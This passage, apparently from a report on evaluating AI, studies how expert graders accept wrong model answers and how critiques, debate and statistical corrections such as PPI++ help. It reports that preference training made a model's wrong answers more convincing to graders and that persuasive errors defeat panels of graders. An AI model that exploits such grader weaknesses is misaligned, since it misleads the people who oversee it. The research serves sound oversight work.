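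The total number of accepted errors also depends on how much people use the system. If a company goes from 1,000 answers a year in the first row to 10,000 in the second, the number of wrong answers it accepts rises from 150 to 600, even though each answer is safer.

### Whether a rising f has been measured

None of these mathematics benchmarks measured f for successive generations of models on the same tasks. *IMProofBench* uses the question author's grade as its main verdict and does not break down the repeat grades by model. The First Proof organisers did not formally grade the first round, and the second round used new problems. The claim that f is rising in AI mathematics is therefore an inference from the kinds of errors graders describe.

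Wen and colleagues did measure an increase in f on the same questions, but they compared one model before and after preference training, which barely changed its accuracy, so their result doesn't show whether f rises because models become more capable.

Researchers could measure the effect of better models by having the same kind of experts grade old and new models' answers to the same questions, without telling them which model wrote each answer. The researchers would need reference labels from a slower, more thorough check, and should report t as well as f. The newer model's wrong answers will mostly be on the harder questions, so researchers should also report f for the questions that both models got wrong. Further comparisons could separate the four mechanisms.

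| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Easy errors disappear first | Compare f for the same type of error in old and new answers |
| Wrong answers are better written | Put the same error into an old model's answer and a new model's answer |
| Tasks are too hard for the grader | Have the new model answer the old, easier questions |
| Rare errors lower vigilance | Mix the same wrong answers into batches with many or few other errors |

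## AI-written critiques as an aid to human graders

As models improve, people find it harder to see their errors, but the models also become better at finding errors. Developers can therefore have a model list the flaws it claims to find in an answer, and give this critique to the grader. The grader still decides whether to accept the answer, but has specific claims to check.

### Why a critique can help and how it can fail

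Checking one claimed flaw usually takes less work than searching a whole answer for flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes a logic puzzle with this property among its test tasks. The solver must make each of nine variables true or false so that every clause in a long formula holds. One attempt made a and f false and g true. Without help, a checker might read many clauses before finding the one that fails. If a critique names the clause "not g, or f, or a", the checker only has to confirm that all three parts are false.

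A grader can reject an attempt after finding one failed clause, but must still check every clause to confirm that it is right. A critique that misses an error can therefore do harm if the grader takes the lack of criticism as a sign that the attempt is sound.

In the earlier 100-answer example, graders accept 16 of the 40 wrong answers. Suppose a critic (a model that writes critiques) points out a real flaw in 24 of the 40, and graders confirm each flaw and reject those answers. If they check the other 16 as carefully as before and again accept 40 percent, they accept only 6 or 7 wrong answers. If they stop checking whenever the critic finds nothing, they accept all 16, as many as without a critic. Even careful graders may accept a number between these two, because the errors that a critic misses are often hard for people to find too.

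AI critics also report errors that don't exist. If these false criticisms persuade the graders to reject 4 more of the 60 correct answers, t, the share of correct answers they accept, falls from 95 to 88 percent. Someone who counted only the wrong answers the graders rejected would miss this decline.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. For instance, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the summary should mention that the setting was a video game. A reader could confirm this quickly because the story's narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve".

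In the main experiment, paid labelers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the model, each with the model's estimate of its helpfulness. The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the others, sometimes doing their best and sometimes deliberately including a flaw that was hard to detect.

Labelers found the deliberate flaw 45 percent of the time with the model's critiques and 27 percent without them. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 95 percent interval for the difference is roughly 4 to 32 points.

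The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. They approved 71 percent of the criticisms from labelers who had help and 73 percent of those from labelers who didn't. Labelers with help wrote more criticisms, so by these figures valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Labelers rated the model's own summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average with critiques, compared with 5.6 without them. These summaries had no reference labels, so the lower ratings could be more accurate or just harsher. Most of the additional criticisms were about minor problems.

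Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, although the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. But the models were better at detecting that a summary was flawed than at explaining why, and there was no evidence that this gap closed as models got larger. The gap matters because a grader can't check a flaw that the critique leaves out.

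### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, mostly on errors that people had planted:

1. A contractor edited code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
3. The contractor ran an existing critic on the code, to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly.
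4. The contractor compared several critiques of the altered code and rated whether each one included the bug.

The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and then trained CriticGPT to score well on it. This is ordinary preference training, except that the raters knew about at least one real bug in each altered program. They agreed with each other more often on whether a critique mentioned that bug than on its other qualities, such as whether it raised trivial complaints.

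For comparison, contractors from the group that helped train ChatGPT wrote their own critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult manuals, yet both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues say the most important reason is that the contractors made fewer comments. They also say that the contractors sometimes didn't know a particular software library and that some of the bugs were very difficult. They add that some people could surely beat the models.

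The inserted bugs were harder to find and more serious than the natural bugs used in a second test. The second test was biased toward easier bugs, because it included only those that a person had already caught. In that test, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63 percent of comparisons.

One example shows how a critique can both help a grader and create extra work. ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opened files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's full path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass, which a grader can confirm in seconds by thinking of "/safedir2". But CriticGPT also flagged that the function opened files only for reading and that its error messages might reveal sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues say it overstated these other problems,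 so a grader who gave all three comments equal weight would misjudge the code.

### People and critics together

In another condition, contractors started with a critique from CriticGPT and could edit it. They often kept or deleted its comments, but less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than the ones contractors wrote alone, though no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than the ones contractors wrote alone.

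The contractors thus seem to have mainly filtered the critic's comments. This is useful when a critic reports bugs that don't exist, but a team that rarely adds comments will find few of the bugs the critic misses.

A longer critique is more likely to include a real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. To control this balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques of each program and selected the one with the highest value of

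reward-model score + λ × number of passages criticised.

Increasing λ favours longer critiques, but the researchers do not know which setting would help graders most. That depends partly on how long people take to check each comment. Suppose every program contains one bug, a critique with two comments catches it half the time, and one with five comments catches it 65 percent of the time. If each comment takes five minutes to check, the longer critique takes 15 more minutes per program, or 100 minutes for each additional bug caught. Graders who could find bugs faster than that by themselves would do better with the shorter critique.

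### Whether critiques improved verdicts

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers.

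The two figures are hard to compare because reviewers with critiques apparently saw only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6 percent refers to "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT had criticised a quarter of the answers, including all the poor ones, this selection alone would have raised the rate from 6 to 24 percent. There were also no reference labels, so problems that CriticGPT invented may have misled some reviewers.

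An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to measuring accuracy. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed all its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Showing them critiques of both solutions did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task. They had sampled ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions, but sampled only one critique of each solution. The critic was also an early version.

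This negative result matters because a grader's job is to judge correctly whether a solution is right. If a critic finds fault with correct and incorrect solutions alike, graders may have more objections and still be unable to tell which solutions are correct.

### Current critics on planted errors

More recent AI critics can review whole scientific papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested general AI models and two commercial review tools on psychology papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) compared twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker in which GPT-5 looks for mistakes, then reviews its list to remove false alarms.

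| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Found by best critic | Found by weakest critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 10 in psychology | 100 | 71% | 30% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in astrophysics | 177 | 71% | 1% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 15 in machine learning | 180 | 81% | 2% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 5 in AI | 90 | 60% | Only one tested |

The best of these rates are about twice the BMJ reviewers' rate, but the comparison is loose because the papers and errors were different. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models found almost all of them, and he then made the errors harder. He also used an AI model to match comments to his planted errors, and checked only some of the results by hand.

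The systems in Litvak's test found different errors, and together they caught 93 of the 100. The seven that they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure, which help readers judge whether the researchers selected favourable results, and none of the critiques mentioned them. Human graders have similar trouble with omissions, as the doctors did when a drafted message left out urgent signs of a blood clot, so AI critiques that also miss omissions give them little protection.

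Combining critics also produces a lot to read. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. At two minutes each, reading them would take about an hour and three quarters per paper. The eleven systems that Litvak ranked made 3,641 comments in total, or 364 per paper before removing duplicates. He did not measure how many of the comments were wrong.

Zubeldia and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, the best and worst of three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. Detailed instructions also helped. Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, found 29 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers with the short request and 61 percent with detailed instructions. The agent had the same tools both times, but it wrote programs to check the papers' numbers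 only when it had the detailed instructions.

Even then, it never opened the cited papers. Skepthical, which had to open them, found 47 percent of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27 percent. In machine learning, several systems did about as well as Skepthical without opening the sources, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature. A grader who relies on a critic to catch misquoted theorems should find out whether the critic reads the works an answer cites.

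### How often critics invent errors

Zubeldia and colleagues also gave the critics clean copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of the errors they reported were clearly false, but the share was much higher for mathematical errors. Across the leading models, 30 percent of the mathematical errors reported in astrophysics papers were false, as were 67 percent of those in machine-learning papers. Only 3 percent of the reported general problems, such as contradictions within a paper, were false. Someone grading AI-written proofs would therefore get the least reliable kind of criticism.

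These rates depend on an automatic judging process, which left out tentative criticisms and counted ambiguous ones separately. The researchers checked the mathematical claims with Skepthical's own mathematics module. This may have favoured Skepthical, since a claim that had already passed the module would probably pass again.

Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 316 mistakes that their checker reported in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83 percent. However, they were judging their own checker. The papers also weren't a random sample, because the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake in each.

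The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 published papers. If 83 percent of these were real and the checker found 60 percent of all mistakes, the average paper would contain about 6.5 real mistakes. Correcting every real mistake on the list would still leave two or three. This estimate assumes, as error seeding does, that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find.

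### Whether a critique narrows the search

The tests on scientific papers measured critics working alone. A grader with a critique may focus on the flaws it lists and neglect the rest of the answer. This is a form of anchoring, in which the first information people receive influences their judgement too much.

The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatic review from a language model. The researchers recorded more than 50 hours of their work. Developers with the automatic review agreed with most of its points and tended to focus on the places it mentioned rather than look for problems elsewhere. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but no greater number of serious ones. They also saved no time and were no more confident.

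People may find the same number of serious problems with a critique as without one, but not the same problems. Suppose a program has six serious bugs, and a developer working alone finds three. An automatic review names two of the six. A developer who confirms both and then searches as carefully as before should find half of the other four, for a total of four. A developer who finds only one of the other four ends up with three, the same total as without the review.

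Experienced developers don't accept everything an AI critic writes. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes a survey in which eight expert developers assessed AI reviews of ten pieces of code and criticised some comments as irrelevant or completely incorrect. But judging the comments was the developers' task, and a reviewer with a deadline may be less careful.

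Users may also prefer an arrangement that makes anchoring more likely. In a field experiment at WirelessCar Sweden, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two AI tools, one that showed developers a review at the start and one that they could consult when they wanted. Developers generally preferred the first, although their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This preference does not show which tool helped them find more bugs.

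A critique may also make graders' ratings more alike. In a small study of peer review reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave four researchers the same ChatGPT critique of a paper that an AI conference had rejected. The researchers rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10, while the conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored the ratings near the middle.

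With one paper and four people, chance could easily explain the difference. The critique also did not make a middling rating inevitable, since ChatGPT gave the paper an 8 when asked to rate it from the same critique. The four researchers found the task easier than an ordinary review, and two never opened the paper. An editor who saw four similar ratings might think they were reached independently, when all four researchers had relied on the same critique.

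Researchers could test for anchoring by planting several errors in each answer and choosing critiques that mention only some of them. They would then randomly assign experts to read the answers with or without the critiques. If experts found fewer of the unmentioned errors with a critique than without one, the critique must have narrowed their search. Another group could write down their own objections before seeing the critique. This might protect them from anchoring, but would use up some of the time the critique was supposed to save.

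### Debate

A critique presents only the case against an answer. In a debate, two models defend opposing answers over several rounds, and a judge chooses between the answers. If one model invents a flaw in the other's answer, the other can explain why the criticism is false.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested debate on QuALITY, the reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. According to McAleese and colleagues, its main finding was that the debaters' persuasiveness correlated positively with the judges' accuracy. They also note that work on debate has mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read. An expert who can read the whole answer and check its sources may gain less from a debate.

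Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. In the earlier two-answer example, seeing both arguments helped because the model was more convincing when it defended the right answer. If its arguments were convincing 90 percent of the time for either answer, exactly one argument would be convincing in 18 percent of cases, and half the time that argument would defend the wrong answer.

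*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* provides some evidence on this assumption, although it did not test debates. When people had little confidence in their own answer, models were equally persuasive whether they argued for the truth or a falsehood. Arguments for falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident in the truth. In one experiment, the advantage of arguing for the truth was smaller for models than for human persuaders, and it may shrink further as models become more persuasive. An opposing model that points out the falsehood could restore some of that advantage, but only if the judge can tell which model is right.

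## Correcting expert-graded scores for wrong answers accepted

Even graders with good critiques will accept some wrong answers, so the score they report will still differ from the true share of correct answers. A benchmark team can correct the score with a short calculation if it knows how often its graders accept wrong answers and reject correct ones, but measuring those rates is harder.

### The formula

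The first section gave the share of answers that graders accept, here called A, as pt + (1 − p)f, where p is the true share of correct answers, and t and f are the shares of correct and wrong answers that graders accept. Solving for p gives

p = (A − f) / (t − f).

Graders would give a score of f to a model that got everything wrong and a score of t to a model that got everything right. The formula divides A's distance above f by the distance from f to t. In the 100-answer example, A is 73 percent, t is 95 percent and f is 40 percent, so p is 0.33 / 0.55, or 60 percent.

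The method comes from disease screening. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the fraction of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the fraction who have the disease, and gave a way to correct it. A test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, just as graders reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. In medicine, t is called sensitivity, which is different from d′, and 1 − f is called specificity.

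A lenient grader can make the reported score too high for weak models and too low for strong ones, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected cancel out when p equals f / (f + 1 − t), which is 89 percent in the example. Grading errors also shrink differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 5.5 here if f and t are the same for both models.

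The formula sometimes gives an impossible result. If graders accepted 35 percent of a model's answers and f were 40 percent, p would be −9 percent. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator, warns that such a result is inconsistent with the assumed error rates. In a small sample, the cause may be chance. Otherwise, the wrong answers used to estimate f were probably more convincing than the model's own wrong answers.

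### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a second model writes more persuasive wrong answers, and graders accept 60 percent of them. They accept 77.5 percent of its answers overall.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 73% | 77.5% |
| f | 40% | 60% |
| Corrected score | 60% | 50% |
| Corrected score if f is 40% for both | 60% | 68% |

Model 2 leads by 4.5 points before the correction and trails by 10 after it. Using the wrong f can be worse than not correcting the scores. If the team measures f on Model 1 and uses that value for both models, Model 2's lead grows to 8 points.

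Real values of f do differ this much. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, f rose from 41 to 65 percent after the same model went through preference training.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind with AI graders. One grader, Mistral Large, scored two small models' answers to biology questions. The difference t − f was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the grader could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected scores put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points (95 percent interval, 19 to 49).

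On mathematics questions, t − f differed less between the two models, and the difference could have been due to chance. The models were almost equally accurate, yet the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Failing to find a difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify using the same rates for both models, especially when the models are close in accuracy.

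### How uncertain a corrected score is

If graders accept 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimate of f is 40 percent, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 0.07. A small error in f shifts the corrected score p in the opposite direction by (1 − p)/(t − f) times the size of that error. In the example this multiplier is 0.73, so the uncertainty in f alone gives p a standard error of about 0.05.

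The other two quantities are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score as

[A(1 − A)/n + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²,

where n is the number of benchmark answers, m₀ the number of wrong answers used to estimate f, and m₁ the number of correct answers used to estimate t. The table applies this to the example.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard error of p |
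|---|---|
| A, from 200 benchmark answers | 5.7 points |
| f, from 50 wrong answers | 5.0 points |
| t, from 50 correct answers | 3.4 points |
| All three | 8.3 points |

The corrected score is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 44 to 76. The uncorrected score is 73 percent, with a narrower interval, from 67 to 79, that excludes the true value.

Fifty planted errors per model would be too few to establish the reversal in the earlier example. At that number, the uncertainty in the two values of f alone gives the 10-point gap a standard error of 11 points, and Model 2's score is more sensitive to f. Even if the team knew A and t exactly, it would need about 240 planted errors per model to distinguish the gap from zero.

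The estimate gets worse as f approaches t, because the formula divides by the difference between them. In the next table, p stays at 60 percent, t at 95 percent and the number of planted errors at 50.

| f | Share accepted | Standard error of p from f alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 2 points |
| 40% | 73% | 5 points |
| 60% | 81% | 8 points |
| 80% | 89% | 15 points |
| 90% | 93% | 34 points |

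If f equals t, graders accept the same share of answers however many are correct. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the estimator fails in this case because its denominator is zero. No statistical method can recover the score from such verdicts, so the team needs graders who can tell right answers from wrong ones.

The confidence interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed relies on a normal approximation and is known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data.

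*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to do this. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar, and measured the model's two error rates on 164 pairs with known labels. Each of its 10,000 bootstrap rounds resampled the 82 reviewed papers and redrew both error rates. It matters that whole papers were resampled, because comments on the same paper are not independent. For the same reason, a benchmark with several answers to each question calls for resampling whole questions.

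### Planted errors and re-review

Planted errors have reliable labels, but the correction works only if graders accept them at the same rate as the model's own errors. If graders accept 25 percent of the planted errors and 40 percent of the model's own, the corrected score in the example is 69 percent, which removes only 4 of the 13 excess points.

A re-review uses the model's own mistakes. More knowledgeable graders, or graders with more time, check a random sample of the answers, and their verdicts serve as reference labels. Rechecking only the accepted answers may not be enough, even though they include the errors that inflate the score. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* describes the same practice in medicine, where doctors usually carry out the confirmatory procedure only on people who test positive.

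However, the team cannot calculate f from the accepted answers alone, because f also depends on how many wrong answers the graders rejected. In the 100-answer example, a re-review would find that 16 of the 73 accepted answers are wrong, leaving 57 correct. Nobody has re-reviewed the 27 rejected answers, so the true score could be anywhere from 57 to 84 percent. If the team also re-reviews them and finds that 3 are correct and 24 are wrong, the score is 57 + 3, or 60 percent, and f is 16/40. In practice, the team would re-review a random sample of each group and scale up the results.

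Re-reviewers may also find the wrong answers persuasive. If they miss 30 percent of the errors that the first graders accepted, the estimate rises from 60 to about 65 percent. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that when reference labels share the graders' errors, a correction can go wrong without any sign. It proposes a way to estimate how much these errors overlap, but every real panel of AI graders it tested violated the method's assumptions.

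Teams can combine the two approaches by planting a few errors among the answers they send for re-review. If the re-reviewers miss many of these errors, their verdicts on the model's own answers are too unreliable to use as reference labels.

### Several graders without reference labels

A third approach estimates graders' error rates from their disagreements, without reference labels. Dawid and Skene developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) for errors in patient records, where nobody knew the true answer.

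Suppose three graders judge every answer. There are eight possible patterns of verdicts, from three acceptances to three rejections. The method looks for the values of p and each grader's t and f that best explain how often each pattern occurs. It starts with a guess about which answers are correct, perhaps the majority verdict, and then repeats two steps:

1. Estimate each grader's t and f, treating the current guesses as the truth.
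2. Use Bayes' rule to update the probability that each answer is correct, giving more weight to the more accurate graders.

The process ends when the numbers stop changing. Its results can differ from a majority vote. If all three graders accept 95 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, and 60 percent of answers are correct, an answer that two graders accept and one rejects has only a 41 percent chance of being correct, because these graders rarely reject a correct answer.

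The basic method assumes that graders err independently of one another among correct answers and among wrong answers. Persuasive errors violate this assumption. Suppose 16 of the 40 wrong answers contain an error no grader can see, so graders accept them 95 percent of the time, the same rate as for correct answers. The other 24 have obvious errors, and graders accept 5 percent of them.

| | True value | Estimate from disagreements |
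|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 60% | 76% |
| f | 41% | 5% |

The verdicts on the 16 persuasive wrong answers look like the verdicts on correct ones, so the method counts those answers as correct. The result is further from the true score than the uncorrected score of about 73 percent. More graders would not help, because they would also accept the 16 answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often AI graders fail together. Nine models from seven families judged the relationship between pairs of sentences, such as whether one followed from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent errors. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that a panel of k graders is worth as

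k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where φ is the average correlation between two graders' errors. With nine graders and a φ of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar graders could exceed 2.6.

Kohli's panel of AI models was right on 72 percent of items, 22 points below what Kohli predicted for independent graders with the same individual error rates. Across four data sets, Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11 percent of this kind of gap. Human specialists trained in different places may share fewer errors, but a proof that uses "standard arguments" in place of a missing step could mislead them all in the same way.

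Asking one AI grader the same question repeatedly cannot replace a panel. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated verdicts on an item were strongly correlated in every condition it examined, and that ignoring this correlation made the estimates biased and overconfident.

The method looks better in a simulation of medical tests. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports that assuming the tests' errors were independent, even wrongly, was much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. The simulation compared estimates of the tests' accuracy, though, and the method would not help a team whose graders all accept the same wrong answers.

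Without any limit on how errors overlap, verdicts alone reveal nothing certain about p. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that the same data are then compatible with any true share from 0 to 100 percent. They also show what a team can conclude if it knows only rough limits on the error rates. If t is at least a and f is at most g, then

(A − g)/(1 − g) ≤ p ≤ A/a,

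with any result below 0 or above 1 replaced by 0 or 1. For a reported score of 73 percent, a t of at least 90 percent and an f of at most 50 percent put the true score between 46 and 81 percent. This range is wide, but it requires no assumption that graders err independently, and a team can report it when it cannot measure f precisely.

### Combining a small re-review with many ordinary grades

If reliable experts can recheck some answers, a team could ignore the original grades and estimate accuracy as the share of rechecked answers that are correct. Prediction-powered inference improves on this by also using the original grades. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and a growing number of AI evaluation studies use it to combine many verdicts from an AI grader with a few human labels. The same calculation works when hurried experts supply the many verdicts and a careful re-review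 supplies the few.

In its simplest form, the estimate is the share of all answers that graders accepted, minus the amount by which they overrated the rechecked sample. If they accepted 73 percent of the full set, and in the sample they accepted 73 percent when only 60 percent were correct, the estimate is 73 − 13, or 60 percent. A refinement called PPI++ gives the ordinary grades less weight when they are less informative:

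p = Y + λ(A − A′).

Here Y is the share of the rechecked sample that is correct, A′ is the share of that sample the first graders accepted, A is the share they accepted among the other answers, and λ is the weight.

Suppose a team rechecks a random 200 of 2,000 graded answers. In the example, the standard error is 3.5 points with the re-review alone, 3.1 with the simple form and 2.8 with PPI++. With PPI++, rechecking 200 answers gives about the same precision as rechecking 300 without using the ordinary grades. If graders cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, λ falls to zero and the estimate depends on the re-review alone, whereas Rogan and Gladen's formula becomes highly unstable.

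On Fiedler's biology questions, Rogan and Gladen's formula with separate error rates for each model put Gemma 0.2 points behind, with an interval too wide to be useful (64 points behind to 53 ahead). With the same number of labels, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.2 points (9.0 to 19.5) when the true lead was 4.8. Fiedler advises caution about every estimate when graders are this poor.

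The choice of method also depends on how the team obtained its labelled answers. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled set and the benchmark. If 75 percent of the labelled answers were correct, graders with the same t and f would overrate that set by only 6 points. Subtracting 6 points from the benchmark score of 73 percent would give 67 percent instead of the true 60 percent. Rogan and Gladen's formula avoids this problem as long as t and f are the same in both sets.

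A team should use Rogan and Gladen's formula when it plants the errors and so decides how many answers are wrong, and prediction-powered inference when it re-reviews a random sample of a model's own answers. The re-review should also follow a sampling plan fixed in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume earlier results did not influence which items people labelled, and it develops one that relaxes this assumption.

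Ordinary grades are not always worth correcting. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI graders on votes from Chatbot Arena. For all seven, the human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than the AI's verdicts corrected with those labels. On an easier benchmark, a corrected AI grader did better than human labels alone. The same choice could arise with an expert-graded benchmark, where checking fewer answers properly might work better than correcting ordinary grades.

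### What GDPval reports

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark graded by experts. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional an average of seven hours. For a public set of 220 tasks, experts compared unlabelled work from models and people and chose the better version. They spent over an hour on each comparison, far longer than the graders in most of the experiments described so far. Experts rated 47.6 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human's, the highest share among the seven models tested.

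The benchmark does not report f and has no exact equivalent, because it measures preference rather than correctness. A similar rate that would be useful is how often graders prefer work that contains a serious error. Patwardhan and colleagues instead report that human graders agreed with each other 71 percent of the time.

Agreement between graders cannot substitute for measuring f. If the graders in the 100-answer example made mistakes independently, two of them would agree on 75 percent of answers whether f was 40 or 60 percent. If every grader accepted every wrong answer, agreement would rise to 94 percent. A benchmark could therefore report higher agreement because its graders had become easier to mislead.

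OpenAI had other experts review some of the grades, but only for tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a person. In about 23 percent of these reviews, the second expert preferred GPT-5's version. Another 29 percent of ratings described GPT-5's work as bad or catastrophic, including about 3 percent that called it catastrophic. These ratings help show how serious the model's failures were.

But the review leaves out the wins, where undetected errors would raise the score. Suppose a model wins 39 of 100 comparisons and loses 61. If second reviewers overturned 23 percent of the losses, the model would gain 14 wins. If they also reviewed the 39 wins, the model would lose some of them, and its score would fall overall if they overturned more than 36 percent. Reviewing only the losses therefore cannot show whether the original score was too high or too low.

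Grading accuracy may vary by model. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed more about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a person's. Graders considered style and formatting as well as accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so a grader who missed a calculation error might have favoured Claude's better-looking document. These findings don't show that the ranking was wrong, but measuring f for each model would help to settle the question.

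OpenAI could measure something close to f with the same kind of graders. It could take AI work that experts had preferred to the human version, plant a serious mistake in it, and have new experts repeat the comparison. If the model still won nearly as often, its other wins should be checked more closely.

### A reporting procedure

Fiedler's checklist for AI graders asks teams to report how they corrected a score, the error rates behind the correction, and the uncertainty in both. A team with expert graders could follow a similar procedure:

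1. Before grading, define a correct answer, including whether a proof with a repairable gap counts. State whether the score describes only these questions or a wider set that they represent.
2. Grade every answer as usual and keep each grader's original verdict, even if a later discussion changes it.
3. For each model, choose a random sample of answers for re-review, including both accepted and rejected ones. Give the re-reviewers more time and do not show them the model's name or the first verdict.
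4. Hide some planted errors in the re-review, written to resemble mistakes that earlier graders missed. Report how many the re-reviewers found, but leave these answers out of the model's score.
5. Report t, f and t − f for each model, with the counts behind them and 95 percent intervals.
6. Calculate the corrected score from the random sample with PPI++. If only planted errors are available, use Rogan and Gladen's formula and say that it assumes natural errors are equally hard to catch.
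7. Calculate intervals with a bootstrap that resamples whole questions, keeping all the models' answers to a question together.
8. Publish the uncorrected and corrected scores side by side. If the interval for the difference between two models includes zero, do not rank one above the other.

The table shows what such a report might contain for the two models in the earlier example, with 500 graded answers each. For simplicity, its intervals use variance formulas that treat all the answers as independent.

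| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected score | 73% (69 to 77) | 77.5% (74 to 81) |
| Answers re-reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Correct answers accepted (t) | 114 of 120, or 95% | 95 of 100, or 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted (f) | 32 of 80, or 40% | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| t − f | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Corrected score | 60% (54 to 66) | 50% (43 to 57) |

Model 1's corrected lead is 10 points, with an interval from about 1 to 19, so the team could report that Model 1 is ahead but not by how much. A re-review of this size would be a modest addition to a benchmark like GDPval, which collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 per model. Graders could spend some of the time they now use to repeat the same kind of comparison on a slower check of fewer answers.
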